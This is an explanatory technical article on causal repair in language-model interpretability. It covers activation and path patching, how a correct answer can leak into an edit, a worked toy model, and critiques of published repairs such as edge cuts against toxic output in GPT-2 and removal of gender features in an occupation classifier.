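# Causal repair of model behaviour: path-specific edits, unconditional edits and leaked answers

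## What a causal repair is and how an answer can leak into it

A causal repair is an edit to an AI model's internals, or to the working steps it writes out, meant to remove a failure and so test what caused it. The practice comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the roles of its parts. A researcher notices that a language model gets some kind of question wrong and forms a diagnosis, for example that one component passes on a misleading cue. The researcher then changes that component, runs the model again on the same questions and counts how many errors disappear.

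If an edit removes the errors, whether that confirms the diagnosis depends on what the edit put in. Push-starting a car works whether the battery is flat or the starter motor has failed, so the driver learns almost nothing from it about which part to replace. Some repairs of language models are similarly uninformative because they bring in the correct answer, or information that determines it, from outside the model's own computation. Such an answer leak can make a repair succeed at a place that had nothing to do with the failure.

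The term also covers AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks over many steps by calling tools. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study that replays failed agent runs with one action changed, defines causal repair as the change in success caused by one action at one point, compared with what the agent would have done. The study distinguishes this from finding the root cause, because its score credits any step from which a single change still leads to success, and the failure may have begun elsewhere. Similarly, an edit inside a network may repair a behaviour even if the problem began in another part of the network.

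### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that total, so Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, describes layers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it.

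Two kinds of layer add to the stream. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers worked out many of these methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 attention layers of 12 heads each. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

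Heads and MLPs all add their outputs to the same stream, which makes it hard to change just one thing. Every later head and MLP can use what a head adds, and so can the final step that produces the logits. Altering a head's output therefore alters what all of them receive.

### Activation patching

An activation is a value that some part of the network takes during a run. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the donor run) and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt (the recipient run), overwriting one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with its saved value. The logits for "Rome"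 and "Paris" show how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for each MLP, one at a time, shows where the landmark's identity matters.

The map covers only what differs between the two prompts. If the donor prompt were an Italian translation of "The Colosseum is in", the same procedure would find the parts that track language but could miss the parts that look up the city.

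Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, write the measured quantity as an indirect effect:

IE = m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x)

Here x is the recipient's input, V is the patched component, v is its ordinary value and v′ is the donor value. The score m can be any number computed from the output, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The "do" marks a value the experimenter sets directly.

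Patching can run in either direction. Denoising copies a value from a clean run into a corrupted one to test whether that value is enough to restore the right behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks. A repair is normally a denoising experiment, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Suppose a component gives the right output only if two earlier components, A and B, are both right. Denoising A alone then doesn't restore the output, because B is still corrupt. A failed repair therefore need not refute a diagnosis. *ReplayRCA* had five failed runs that none of its tested models could repair with one action, and it points out that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

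Redundancy causes the opposite problem. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and stop after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". They found three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they knocked out all three, other heads copied it instead, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent.

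Heimersheim and Nanda also give a hypothetical example relevant to repairs. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of the word "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Patching a clean value into that neuron alone restores "Prize", even though the head's output in the recipient run is still corrupt, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's clean output. A later patch copies over more of the finished computation. At the extreme, copying over the whole residual stream after the last layer transplants the donor's answer, which would correct any error.

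### Patching a path

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads, which patching the whole head cannot do. The method uses an original prompt, a second prompt (in their case the same sentence with three unrelated names), a sender head, and one or more receivers, which can be the inputs of later heads or the final state of the residual stream.

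1. Run the model on both prompts and save every activation.
2. Set up a third run on the original prompt. Freeze all heads at their original outputs, except the sender, which gets its output from the second prompt.
3. Carry out that run and let the MLPs recompute.
4. Record the value that each receiver would have taken.
5. Run the model on the original prompt once more, insert the recorded values at the receivers, and let everything after them recompute as usual.

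The freezing in step 2 blocks every route that passes through an intermediate head. On normal runs, GPT-2 small scored the right name an average of 3.56 logits above the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the output, this gap fell sharply for three late heads and rose for two others, so those two heads normally reduce it.

The quantity behind this procedure comes from the statistics of cause and effect. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable is a function f of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, consider a cause Z that changes from a reference value z* to a new value z, and a chosen set of arrows g. Parents connected by arrows in g pass on their new values. All other parents stay at the values they would have had under z*.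 Each function f therefore gives way to

f_g(pa(g), u) = f(pa(g), pa(ḡ)*, u)

where pa(g) stands for the parents on chosen arrows, pa(ḡ)* for the remaining parents at their reference values, and u for background conditions. The path-specific effect is the outcome under z minus the outcome under z*, Y_z(u) − Y_z*(u), with both computed in the modified model. In plain words, on-path inputs change and off-path inputs stay at baseline.

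Avin and colleagues use the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. One way to study how the drug and the antibiotics interact is to ask how AZT would affect survival if patients received the antibiotics they would have received without AZT. Avin and colleagues prove that no set of controlled experiments can determine this effect in general, because the same patient's pneumonia would have to affect survival as it does under AZT but affect antibiotic treatment as it does without AZT.

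Networks are more obliging than patients, because a researcher can compute the same part twice with different inputs. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, build their general version of the method on this. They take a network with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, whose output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x enters in four places, one for each route to the output, and each place gets its own copy:

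f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Changing x₃ alone changes what travels through f₀ and then f₁, while changing the whole output of f₀ changes x₃ and x₁ together. If f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input and x = 1, the output is 12. Using a counterfactual input of 0 for x₃ alone changes the output to 4, and using it for both x₃ and x₁ changes the output to 2. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their construction equals the path-specific effect exactly in a deterministic network. However, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the effect along one path can depend on what the other paths carry.

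### Where an edit acts and when it acts

Edits differ in where they act and when they act. A path-specific edit changes what travels along chosen connections and leaves the component's other connections as they were, while a component-wide edit changes the component's whole output. An unconditional edit applies to every input, while a gated edit applies only when a detector finds the fault. The two choices are independent, so an edit can follow exactly the right path and still do harm because it also applies to inputs where the fault is absent.

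A common unconditional edit is the steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal state to push its behaviour one way. A common detector is the probe, a small classifier trained to pick out a piece of information from that state. A reliable probe shows only that the information is present. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that probes could still decode a belief in a model's upper layers, where patching it no longer changed what the model recommended.

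Scoring an edit requires counting both the wrong answers it corrects (fixed) and the right answers it spoils (broken). The net gain is fixed minus broken. The broken count is easy to overlook. For example, *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed agent runs, computes its "Repair Rate" over failed runs only, so the rate cannot include spoiled answers. The paper also reports overall accuracy.

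### A toy model

A model small enough to check by hand shows how these choices come apart. It answers yes (+) or no (−) according to the sign of

m = e + 1.5s

Here e is the evidence in the prompt, which is +1 for yes, −1 for no, and 0 if there is none. The cue s is the user's guess, +1 or −1. The correct answer is whatever the evidence supports, or the user's guess when there is no evidence. The cue also sets the tone of the reply, cheerful for +1 and cautious for −1. All six combinations of e and s are equally common.

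| e | s | Correct answer | m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | + | 2.5 | right |
| +1 | −1 | + | −0.5 | wrong |
| −1 | +1 | − | 0.5 | wrong |
| −1 | −1 | − | −2.5 | right |
| 0 | +1 | + | 1.5 | right |
| 0 | −1 | − | −1.5 | right |

The model gets four out of six right. It gets the other two wrong because the cue outweighs the evidence when they disagree. The next table compares several edits. The gold label is the correct answer recorded in the dataset, written here as +1 or −1.

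| Edit | Fixed | Broken | Net | Right out of 6 | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the path from s to the answer, every input | 2 | 1 (expected) | +1 | 5 (expected) | kept |
| Cut that path only when evidence is present | 2 | 0 | +2 | 6 | kept |
| Delete s entirely, every input | 2 | 1 (expected) | +1 | 5 (expected) | lost |
| Delete s entirely when evidence is present | 2 | 0 | +2 | 6 | lost on 4 inputs |
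| Add 3 to m, every input | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | kept |
| Add 4 × the gold label | 2 | 0 | +2 | 6 | kept |
| Add 4 × a wrong label | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | kept |

Cutting the path everywhere is a path-specific edit in exactly the right place, but it still causes errors. With no evidence and no cue, m is 0 and the model has to guess, so it gets one of the two evidence-absent cases wrong on average. Gating the cut prevents these errors. Deleting the cue as a component gives the same answers as cutting the path but also ruins the tone, which a researcher who scores only the answers would not notice.

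The constant push of +3 is a crude steering vector towards "yes". It fixes the case where the evidence favoured "yes" and the user guessed "no", but it breaks two cases where "no" was correct.

The gold-label push scores a perfect six, the same as the gated cut, but it leaves the faulty path untouched, so the cue still contributes 1.5s to every sum. The push outweighs the cue because no value of m in the model exceeds 2.5 in magnitude. When the push is given the wrong label, its score drops from six to zero, which shows that the score came from the label. The gated cut doesn't use labels, so swapping them could not affect it.

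### How the answer gets in

Few researchers would add the correct answer to a model's output and call it a repair. The leaks that matter are less direct, and they can enter at several points:

- The gold label can set the edit's target, as in the toy model, where it fixes the direction of the push.
- The training objective can reward correct answers while the researcher fits the edit.
- The donor run can come from a prompt that the model already answers correctly, or from a prompt that contains the answer.
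- The researcher can supply a correct intermediate step, such as the name of a country when the question asks for the capital of the country where some landmark stands.
- The researcher can try many sites or strengths on each item and keep whichever produces the right answer.
- The gate can use the gold label to decide which items to edit.
- An oracle posterior can hand the model the exact probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign given the evidence.

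A leak of this sort is sometimes legitimate. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, gives the agent a summary of the exact posterior about the other party in every round and lets the agent choose its offer and message. This removes errors of belief, so any remaining errors must come from the agent's strategy. But the resulting improvement doesn't prove where the model's own belief went wrong.

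An answer can also leak in through the donor run. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) examines models that search a code base for the place to change. In its patching experiment, the clean prompt contains an injected line with the correct location, and the corrupted prompt has a distractor of the same length instead. Patching between these runs can trace how a model passes on a location given in its prompt, but it cannot show how the model would have found that location alone, and the paper does not claim that it can.

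Selection and gating are the hardest leaks to see because the edit itself may contain no label. If a researcher tries pushes of −3, 0 and +3 on each input in the toy model and keeps the one that works, the score is six out of six. Each push is a constant, but choosing the one that works requires the answer. A gate also leaks the answer if it opens only on items that the answer key marks wrong. On a yes/no question, knowing that an answer is wrong is the same as knowing the right one, so with this gate, an edit that just flips the sign of m would also score six.

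How much such a gate reveals depends on how many answers are possible. *CausalVerify* (2026), which tests language models on statistical analyses of cause and effect, allowed one repair attempt for each failed analysis. The model saw either the error message from its crashed program or a statement that its estimate and standard error fell outside the accepted range. It was not told the correct value, or the size or direction of the miss. Over 141 scored attempts, the rate of full recovery was 14.3 per cent. It was 16.1 per cent for analyses that had crashed and 11.1 per cent for those that had run and given wrong numbers. The crash reports do not use the answer key. The "outside the range" message does, but it rules out very little for a numerical estimate, whereas the same message on a yes/no question would reveal the answer.

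### Success that would have come anyway

The argument against leaked repairs is short. If an edit would succeed whether or not the diagnosis is true, its success does not favour the diagnosis. Write D for the diagnosis and R for a successful repair. Bayes' rule gives

P(D | R) / P(not D | R) = [P(R | D) / P(R | not D)] × [P(D) / P(not D)]

The last factor is the odds on the diagnosis before the experiment, and the ratio in square brackets is all that the experiment contributes. When that ratio is 1, the odds don't change. This is the case for the gold-label push in the toy model, which would correct any yes/no model whose m stays below 4 in absolute value, whatever caused its errors. Partial leaks move the ratio towards 1 but not necessarily all the way, so they can weaken the evidence without eliminating it.

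A high success rate estimates only P(R | D). To estimate P(R | not D), researchers need a matched control, an edit of the same size, place and procedure that lacks the ingredient under test. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* uses a simple control that changes the content of the edit but keeps its place. When the experimenters blended a vector for a chosen belief half and half with the model's own state across eight layers, the recommendation followed the new belief. A random vector blended in the same way barely changed the answer, so disturbing the model's state does not by itself explain the effect.

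To support a claim about location, an experiment should instead apply the same procedure at a different place. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* compared the ten heads with the largest patching effect against randomly chosen heads. In a model with 32 billion parameters, disabling the top ten lowered the share of first actions aimed at the correct location by 0.17 more than disabling random heads did. At 4 billion parameters, the logits changed but the actions did not. At 1.7 billion, every set of heads that mattered for the score was also necessary for making any tool call, so the experimenters could not tell a specific effect from general breakage.

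Studies have not always included such controls. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) lists many studies that validated a location by editing it, and objects that such an edit alone does not show whether success grows with the strength of the localisation, whether the behaviour requires an edit at that place, or whether editing some other place would have worked better.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, built a case in which the inference fails outright. They started from an earlier method for making a model more truthful, which adds a fixed vector to the outputs of a few attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe at each head to tell truthful answers from false ones, and took the 16 heads with the most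 accurate probes as the diagnosed location. The vector at each head was the difference between its average activation on truthful answers and on false ones. The same method did much worse on random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which made the diagnosis look very good.

They then replaced the recipe with a trained edit, a small change at the chosen heads fitted to raise the probability of the truthful answer relative to the false one. At the diagnosed heads, this edit did about as well as training with no restriction on heads, but it often did just as well at the random heads. When they tried single heads drawn at random, 5 of 24 matched the unrestricted result, and none of those 5 had an especially accurate probe.

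The correct answers entered here through the training objective. This is subtler than adding the answer to the output, because the edit had no labels for questions kept out of training. Training had optimized the edit to produce truthful answers in general, and many different sets of heads had enough capacity for that. The trained edit was also more flexible than the original vector, because its strength varied with the heads' activations on each input, making it a kind of soft gate. The original vector had the same strength on every input.

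The evidence is limited to one model and one behaviour, and edits at the diagnosed heads still gave slightly better multiple-choice scores. Even so, a single case is enough to show that an edit working at a site doesn't establish that the behaviour is located there, though it doesn't show that all edits are uninformative. The cruder fixed vector often had no noticeable effect at random heads, and an edit that can fail at the wrong place is a better test than one that cannot. Wang and Veitch reply that the original recipe derives both the location and the vector from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe may also get a noisy vector and look unimportant for that reason alone. Giving every site an equally good edit would settle the matter, but the usual way to find a good edit is to train it on correct answers, which reintroduces the leak.

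## Cutting selected routes: toxic text in GPT-2 and gender cues in an occupation classifier

A researcher must identify a faulty path before cutting it. The toy model had one suspicious path, but a real network has thousands, and the method used to find the faulty ones may also leak the answer. Two repairs from 2023 and 2024 used different methods to select the cuts. One learned them from examples of bad output. In the other, people reviewed a list of the model's internal features and removed those unrelated to the task. Both repairs applied the cuts to every input.

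### Twelve edges in GPT-2

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, set out to stop GPT-2 small from writing toxic text. They first represented the model as a graph. The input to a head is the sum of the initial token vectors and the outputs of every head and MLP in earlier layers, and they count each term of that sum as one edge. The graph has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output. Joining every pair would give 12,403 edges, but heads in the same layer cannot feed each other, and excluding those pairs leaves 11,611.

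Cutting the edge from A to B means replacing A's term in the sum that B receives, while every other component still gets A's real output. Zero ablation replaces the term with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with A's average output over the training text. The average is closer to a neutral input, because a zero can act on B as a strong and unusual signal if A's output is never near zero in normal use.

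To find the edges, Li and colleagues gave each one a weight w between 0 and 1, so that B receives

w·v_A + (1 − w)·μ_A

where v_A is A's actual output and μ_A is the replacement. All the weights start at 1. Training leaves the model's own parameters alone and adjusts the weights to minimise

L(ordinary text) − α·L(toxic text) + λ·(penalty for cutting edges)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The minus sign rewards bad predictions on toxic text. The factor λ grows during training, so the search first finds effective cuts and then undoes the unnecessary ones. At the end, every weight becomes 0 or 1. The ordinary text was 10,000 samples of web pages, and the toxic text came from posts on 4chan's politics board that an automatic scorer rated above 0.9 for toxicity.

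The zero-ablation search cut 12 edges and the mean-ablation search cut 84. Li and colleagues compared them with three ways of changing the model's parameters. Joint fine-tuning uses the same trade-off between ordinary and toxic text. Gradient ascent trains the model only to predict toxic text badly. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model to produce toxic text, then subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original model's parameters.

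| Model | Loss on toxic text | Toxicity of output | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Same, after a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.954 | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 5.027 | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 4.895 | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 5.357 | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 11.817 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
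| Gradient ascent | 21.339 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

The toxicity columns give a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for the model's continuations of toxic prompts. The worst prompts are those where the original model scored above 0.9. Cutting 12 edges lowered average toxicity by a little over a quarter and barely changed the loss on ordinary text. Joint fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic output, but the model then predicted ordinary text much worse when it followed toxic text.

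Li and colleagues claim that the 12-edge cut beats task arithmetic on every measure. Their table doesn't support this, because the goal was to raise the loss on toxic text and task arithmetic raised it more. They define removing a behaviour as pushing the model's loss on it above some threshold, yet the 12-edge cut raised the loss on toxic text by only 0.073, which makes each toxic token about 7 per cent less likely. The 84-edge model writes less toxic text than the original but predicts it slightly better, and its predictions of ordinary text also improved. So the cuts changed what the model tends to write much more than its ability to predict toxic text.

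As a test of where toxicity comes from, the experiment has the same weakness that Wang and Veitch found in trained edits. No earlier diagnosis had linked these 12 edges to toxicity. The search chose them because cutting them worked on labelled examples, and there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 12 edges from 11,611. Li and colleagues reasonably argue that a cut can only withhold information, which limits what training can introduce. They could have learned the mask again from different toxic posts to see whether the same edges came up, but they report no such control.

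They did guard against a trivial solution in a smaller experiment that aimed to make a network that reads handwritten digits fail on the digit 3. The obvious solution would be to cut the edges into the output for "3", so they merged the digits into pairs, with each pair sharing an output. Cutting 400 of roughly 38,000 edges reduced accuracy on new 3s from near perfect to 21 per cent, where chance is 20. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99 to 97 per cent.

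### Crossing out gender features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only professional biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier was linear and took its input from inside Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Gender predicts occupation perfectly in this training set, so a classifier that has learned gender does as well on it as one that has learned occupation. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

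Heads and neurons tend to do several unrelated jobs, which makes them hard to judge. Marks and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite an internal state x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is on the current input. Only a few features are active at once. b is a constant, and ε is what the features don't capture, which here is between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance. Volunteer raters, mostly machine-learning researchers, scored the leading features for this task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the leading neurons.

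The repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance depends on each feature, using gradients to approximate the effect of setting it to zero. Keep the features with large effects (67 in this case).
2. Inspect each one by looking at the passages of general text that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change most when it is absent.
3. Set to zero, on every input, all features that seem irrelevant to the task.
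4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the original training set.

Marks and colleagues inspected the 67 features themselves and cut 55. One of the features they cut responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes words like "husband" and "née" more likely. The features they kept include one for "RN" and "nurse".

Zeroing a feature is a component-wide edit to a very small component. It has no side effects here because the classifier has only one output. If the edited model also had to write prose, the missing features would probably matter, as the tone of the reply did in the toy model.

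They scored each classifier's outputs twice, once against occupation and once against gender. A gender score of 50 per cent means the output carries no information about gender. Because the four groups are equal in size, the two scores determine accuracy in each half of the test set. If P is the occupation score and G the gender score, accuracy is P + G − 50 on biographies that fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and P − G + 50 on the rest. The last two columns of the table come from these formulas.

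| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Fits the pattern | Breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

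The feature skyline estimates how well the cutting could work with gender labels, which SHIFT doesn't get. It uses those labels to remove the 55 features that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set. People who never used the labels did equally well.

Marks and colleagues also report accuracy in the worst of the four groups, where SHIFT seems to beat the skyline by 76.0 to 62.9. Either the 62.9 is wrong or the groups were not equal in size. The skyline averages 84.2 on the two groups that break the pattern, so if those groups were equal and accuracy on one was 62.9, accuracy on the other would have to be 105.5. If the worst group was one of the other two, the required accuracy would be even higher. The figures support at most a tie between SHIFT and the skyline.

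### How much the inspectors supplied

The inspection required only 67 yes-or-no judgements, none of them about a biography in the dataset, but it supplied information that the training data lacked. Examples of male professors and female nurses cannot show whether the label means "nurse" or "woman", however many there are. Someone who knows that the task is about occupation can resolve this ambiguity immediately, which also determines the right answer for every male nurse and female professor in the test.

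This is a mild answer leak, because it reveals what the task is but leaves the model to answer individual items. The repair could still have failed, since removing gender features would have achieved nothing if the classifier had depended on, say, the length of the biographies. Its success is therefore evidence for the diagnosis. The retraining step is further evidence, because it used the original labels, which would have rewarded the classifier for relying on gender again. Its gender score fell from 54.0 to 52.0, which suggests that little usable gender information was left.

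The keyword classifier in the table suggests how much can be achieved with the task description alone. A person supplies 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and the classifier may use only the similarity between a biography and each word. It reaches 83.3 per cent and so achieves about four-fifths of the gain that SHIFT makes before retraining, while looking inside the model added the remaining five points.

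Two further points weaken the comparison with the skyline. The number 55 came from the human inspection, so the skyline depended partly on the judgement it was supposed to benchmark. Marks and colleagues also present SHIFT as a method that needs no advance knowledge of the unwanted signal, but they had built this dataset around gender, so the inspectors knew what to look for. A fairer test would use inspectors who know only that the classifier separates professors from nurses.

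The neuron skyline is a partial control. It removes 55 neurons, also chosen with the gender labels, and does much worse, so removing 55 well-chosen units is not enough by itself. The match is imperfect because the neurons were set to their averages and the features to zero. Removing 55 of the 67 features at random would have been a closer control for the choice of features.

### When a cut on every input does harm

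The overall score hides a difference between the groups. SHIFT raised accuracy by 60 points on biographies that break the pattern and lowered it by 6.8 points on those that fit it. Accuracy fell on the second group because some biographies say little about the person's work, and the classifier had been using gender to get these right. An evaluator who tested only on male professors and female nurses would have seen accuracy fall from 99.3 to 92.5 per cent and concluded that the repair did damage.

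Whether the cut pays therefore depends on the inputs that the classifier will meet. If a share p of them fits the pattern, the cut raises accuracy when

60 × (1 − p) > 6.8 × p

which holds for p below about 0.90. After retraining the limit is about 0.94. Above these values, a classifier that uses gender is more accurate overall, although it still gets most male nurses and female professors wrong.

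A route can thus be unwanted for two reasons. It may carry no useful information on the inputs the model will see, in which case cutting it everywhere doesn't reduce accuracy on average. Or it may be informative but illegitimate, as gender would be in a tool that screens job applicants, and then someone has decided to accept the lost accuracy. Marks and colleagues take the second view, arguing that a signal is objectionable if nobody intended the model to use it, however well it predicts. If neither reason applies, a gated edit becomes attractive, as it was in the toy model.

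The same applies to toxic text. A chatbot shouldn't continue an abusive post with more abuse, but a moderation tool built on the same model may need to predict such posts well. The small change in ordinary loss after the 12-edge cut doesn't show whether the model would still work for moderation, because the web pages that Li and colleagues tested on contain little toxic text.

### When routes interact

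SHIFT ranks features by the effect of removing each one alone, and that effect can depend heavily on the state of the rest of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues separate out this dependence. Let a be a clean prompt, a′ a corrupted one, and Y(a′, M(a)) the output when component M keeps its clean value while everything else starts from the corrupted prompt. The total effect of the change of prompt, Y(a) − Y(a′), is the sum of three parts:

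- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- Pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)
- Interaction: INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Denoising M measures PIE, while noising it measures PIE + INT. Suppose the output is 1 if either M or another component is clean, and 0 otherwise. PIE and PDE are then both 1 and INT is −1, so noising M alone doesn't change the output. If the output is 1 only when both components are clean, PIE and PDE are 0 and INT is 1.

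Real heads can come close to the first case. In the task where GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to", one of the heads that copy the right name has a PIE of 2.575 logits and an INT of −2.281. Noising this head causes a drop of only 0.294 logits, so it ranks twelfth by the damage from removing it, but first by PIE.

The interaction disappears if the change of prompt doesn't affect M, if it doesn't affect the routes around M, or if later layers only add up what they receive. It also tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. When prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rankings by noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the name task with unrelated replacement names.

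Groups of components interact too. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3.68 logits, but replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads raise this preference while the circuit is working, but lower it once the circuit's outputs are replaced.

SHIFT can miss a gender feature that has little effect while other gender features are active, because the feature would not make the list of 67 that inspectors see. The final gender score of 54.0 suggests that little was missed this way. The mask in *Circuit Breaking* is less prone to this problem, since training adjusted all the edges together and scored the output of the whole edited model. However, the 12 edges work as a set, so the result doesn't show what any one of them does.

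### Self-repair after a cut

The backup heads that take over on the name task in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage such backups. A model could therefore keep using a faulty cue through a backup route even after the intended route was correctly cut.

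Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after removing single heads, using general text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

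Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the transformer computes logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that is left, including whatever else favoured the right word, though this hardly counts as repair. They put this contribution at around 30 per cent, which they regard as a rough guide. They warn that other cases may also be side effects of pushing the model into states that no real input produces, and they recommend either holding LayerNorm fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

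Against the idea that all of it is such a side effect stands a well-controlled experiment by Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They went back to the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and the eight backups that earlier work had documented. Their method scores every other head by how much more its removal matters once the three main heads are gone:

score(u) = E(effect of removing u without the main heads) − E(effect of removing u with them)

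where E measures the size of the change in the output distribution. The score separated the backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Then came the matched control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they took the 16 whose removal best matched that of the real set in the damage to the task, the size of the change in output and the depth in the network. Removing those sets exposed the backups no better than chance, at 0.40. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but froze the heads that their method had picked at their normal outputs, performance dropped sharply. So the compensation depends on which heads are missing, and specific other heads carry it.

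Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, accept that components compensate but deny that anything switches on. In their account, the compensating parts were already pulling against the main signal in the intact model, and removing the signal releases the pull. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, by varying the signal in one or two key neurons. At a dose λ of +1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it sits midway between its values for a true statement and the matching false one, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. The contribution of a downstream unit r followed a straight line,

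E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

for 68 of the 81 units they tested. A backup that waits for a failure should stay flat and then jump. For 52 of the 68, γ was negative, which makes them counterweights. One in the model Gemma lowered the score of the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 at a strong enough dose.

On this scale, the usual ablations change a neuron by an amount that nobody chose. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart. The neutral value is 3. Setting the neuron to 0 moves it well past the "true" value. This imposes an exaggerated "true" on every statement, even though a researcher may think the signal has been deleted.

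The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Gong and colleagues show that compensation is specific to the missing heads, but a fixed counterweight would be specific too, because it responds only to a particular signal. Their control therefore rules out a general reaction to damage but not fixed counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task fit their line, all of them as counterweights. Their main evidence, though, comes from a single task in which they read the answer at one token. They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But they swapped values between paired prompts, whereas Rushing and Nanda replaced whole heads with unrelated outputs, so both figures may be right for their own settings.

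Counterweights can make path-specific edits backfire. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net effect of 0.3x. Suppose the first component carries a misleading cue. Deleting that component reduces the net effect to zero. Cutting only its direct path to the output leaves the counterweight in place, so the cue now contributes −0.7x and pushes the answer the other way, more than twice as strongly as before. The path-specific edit is therefore worse than deletion unless the researcher also cuts the path to the counterweight.

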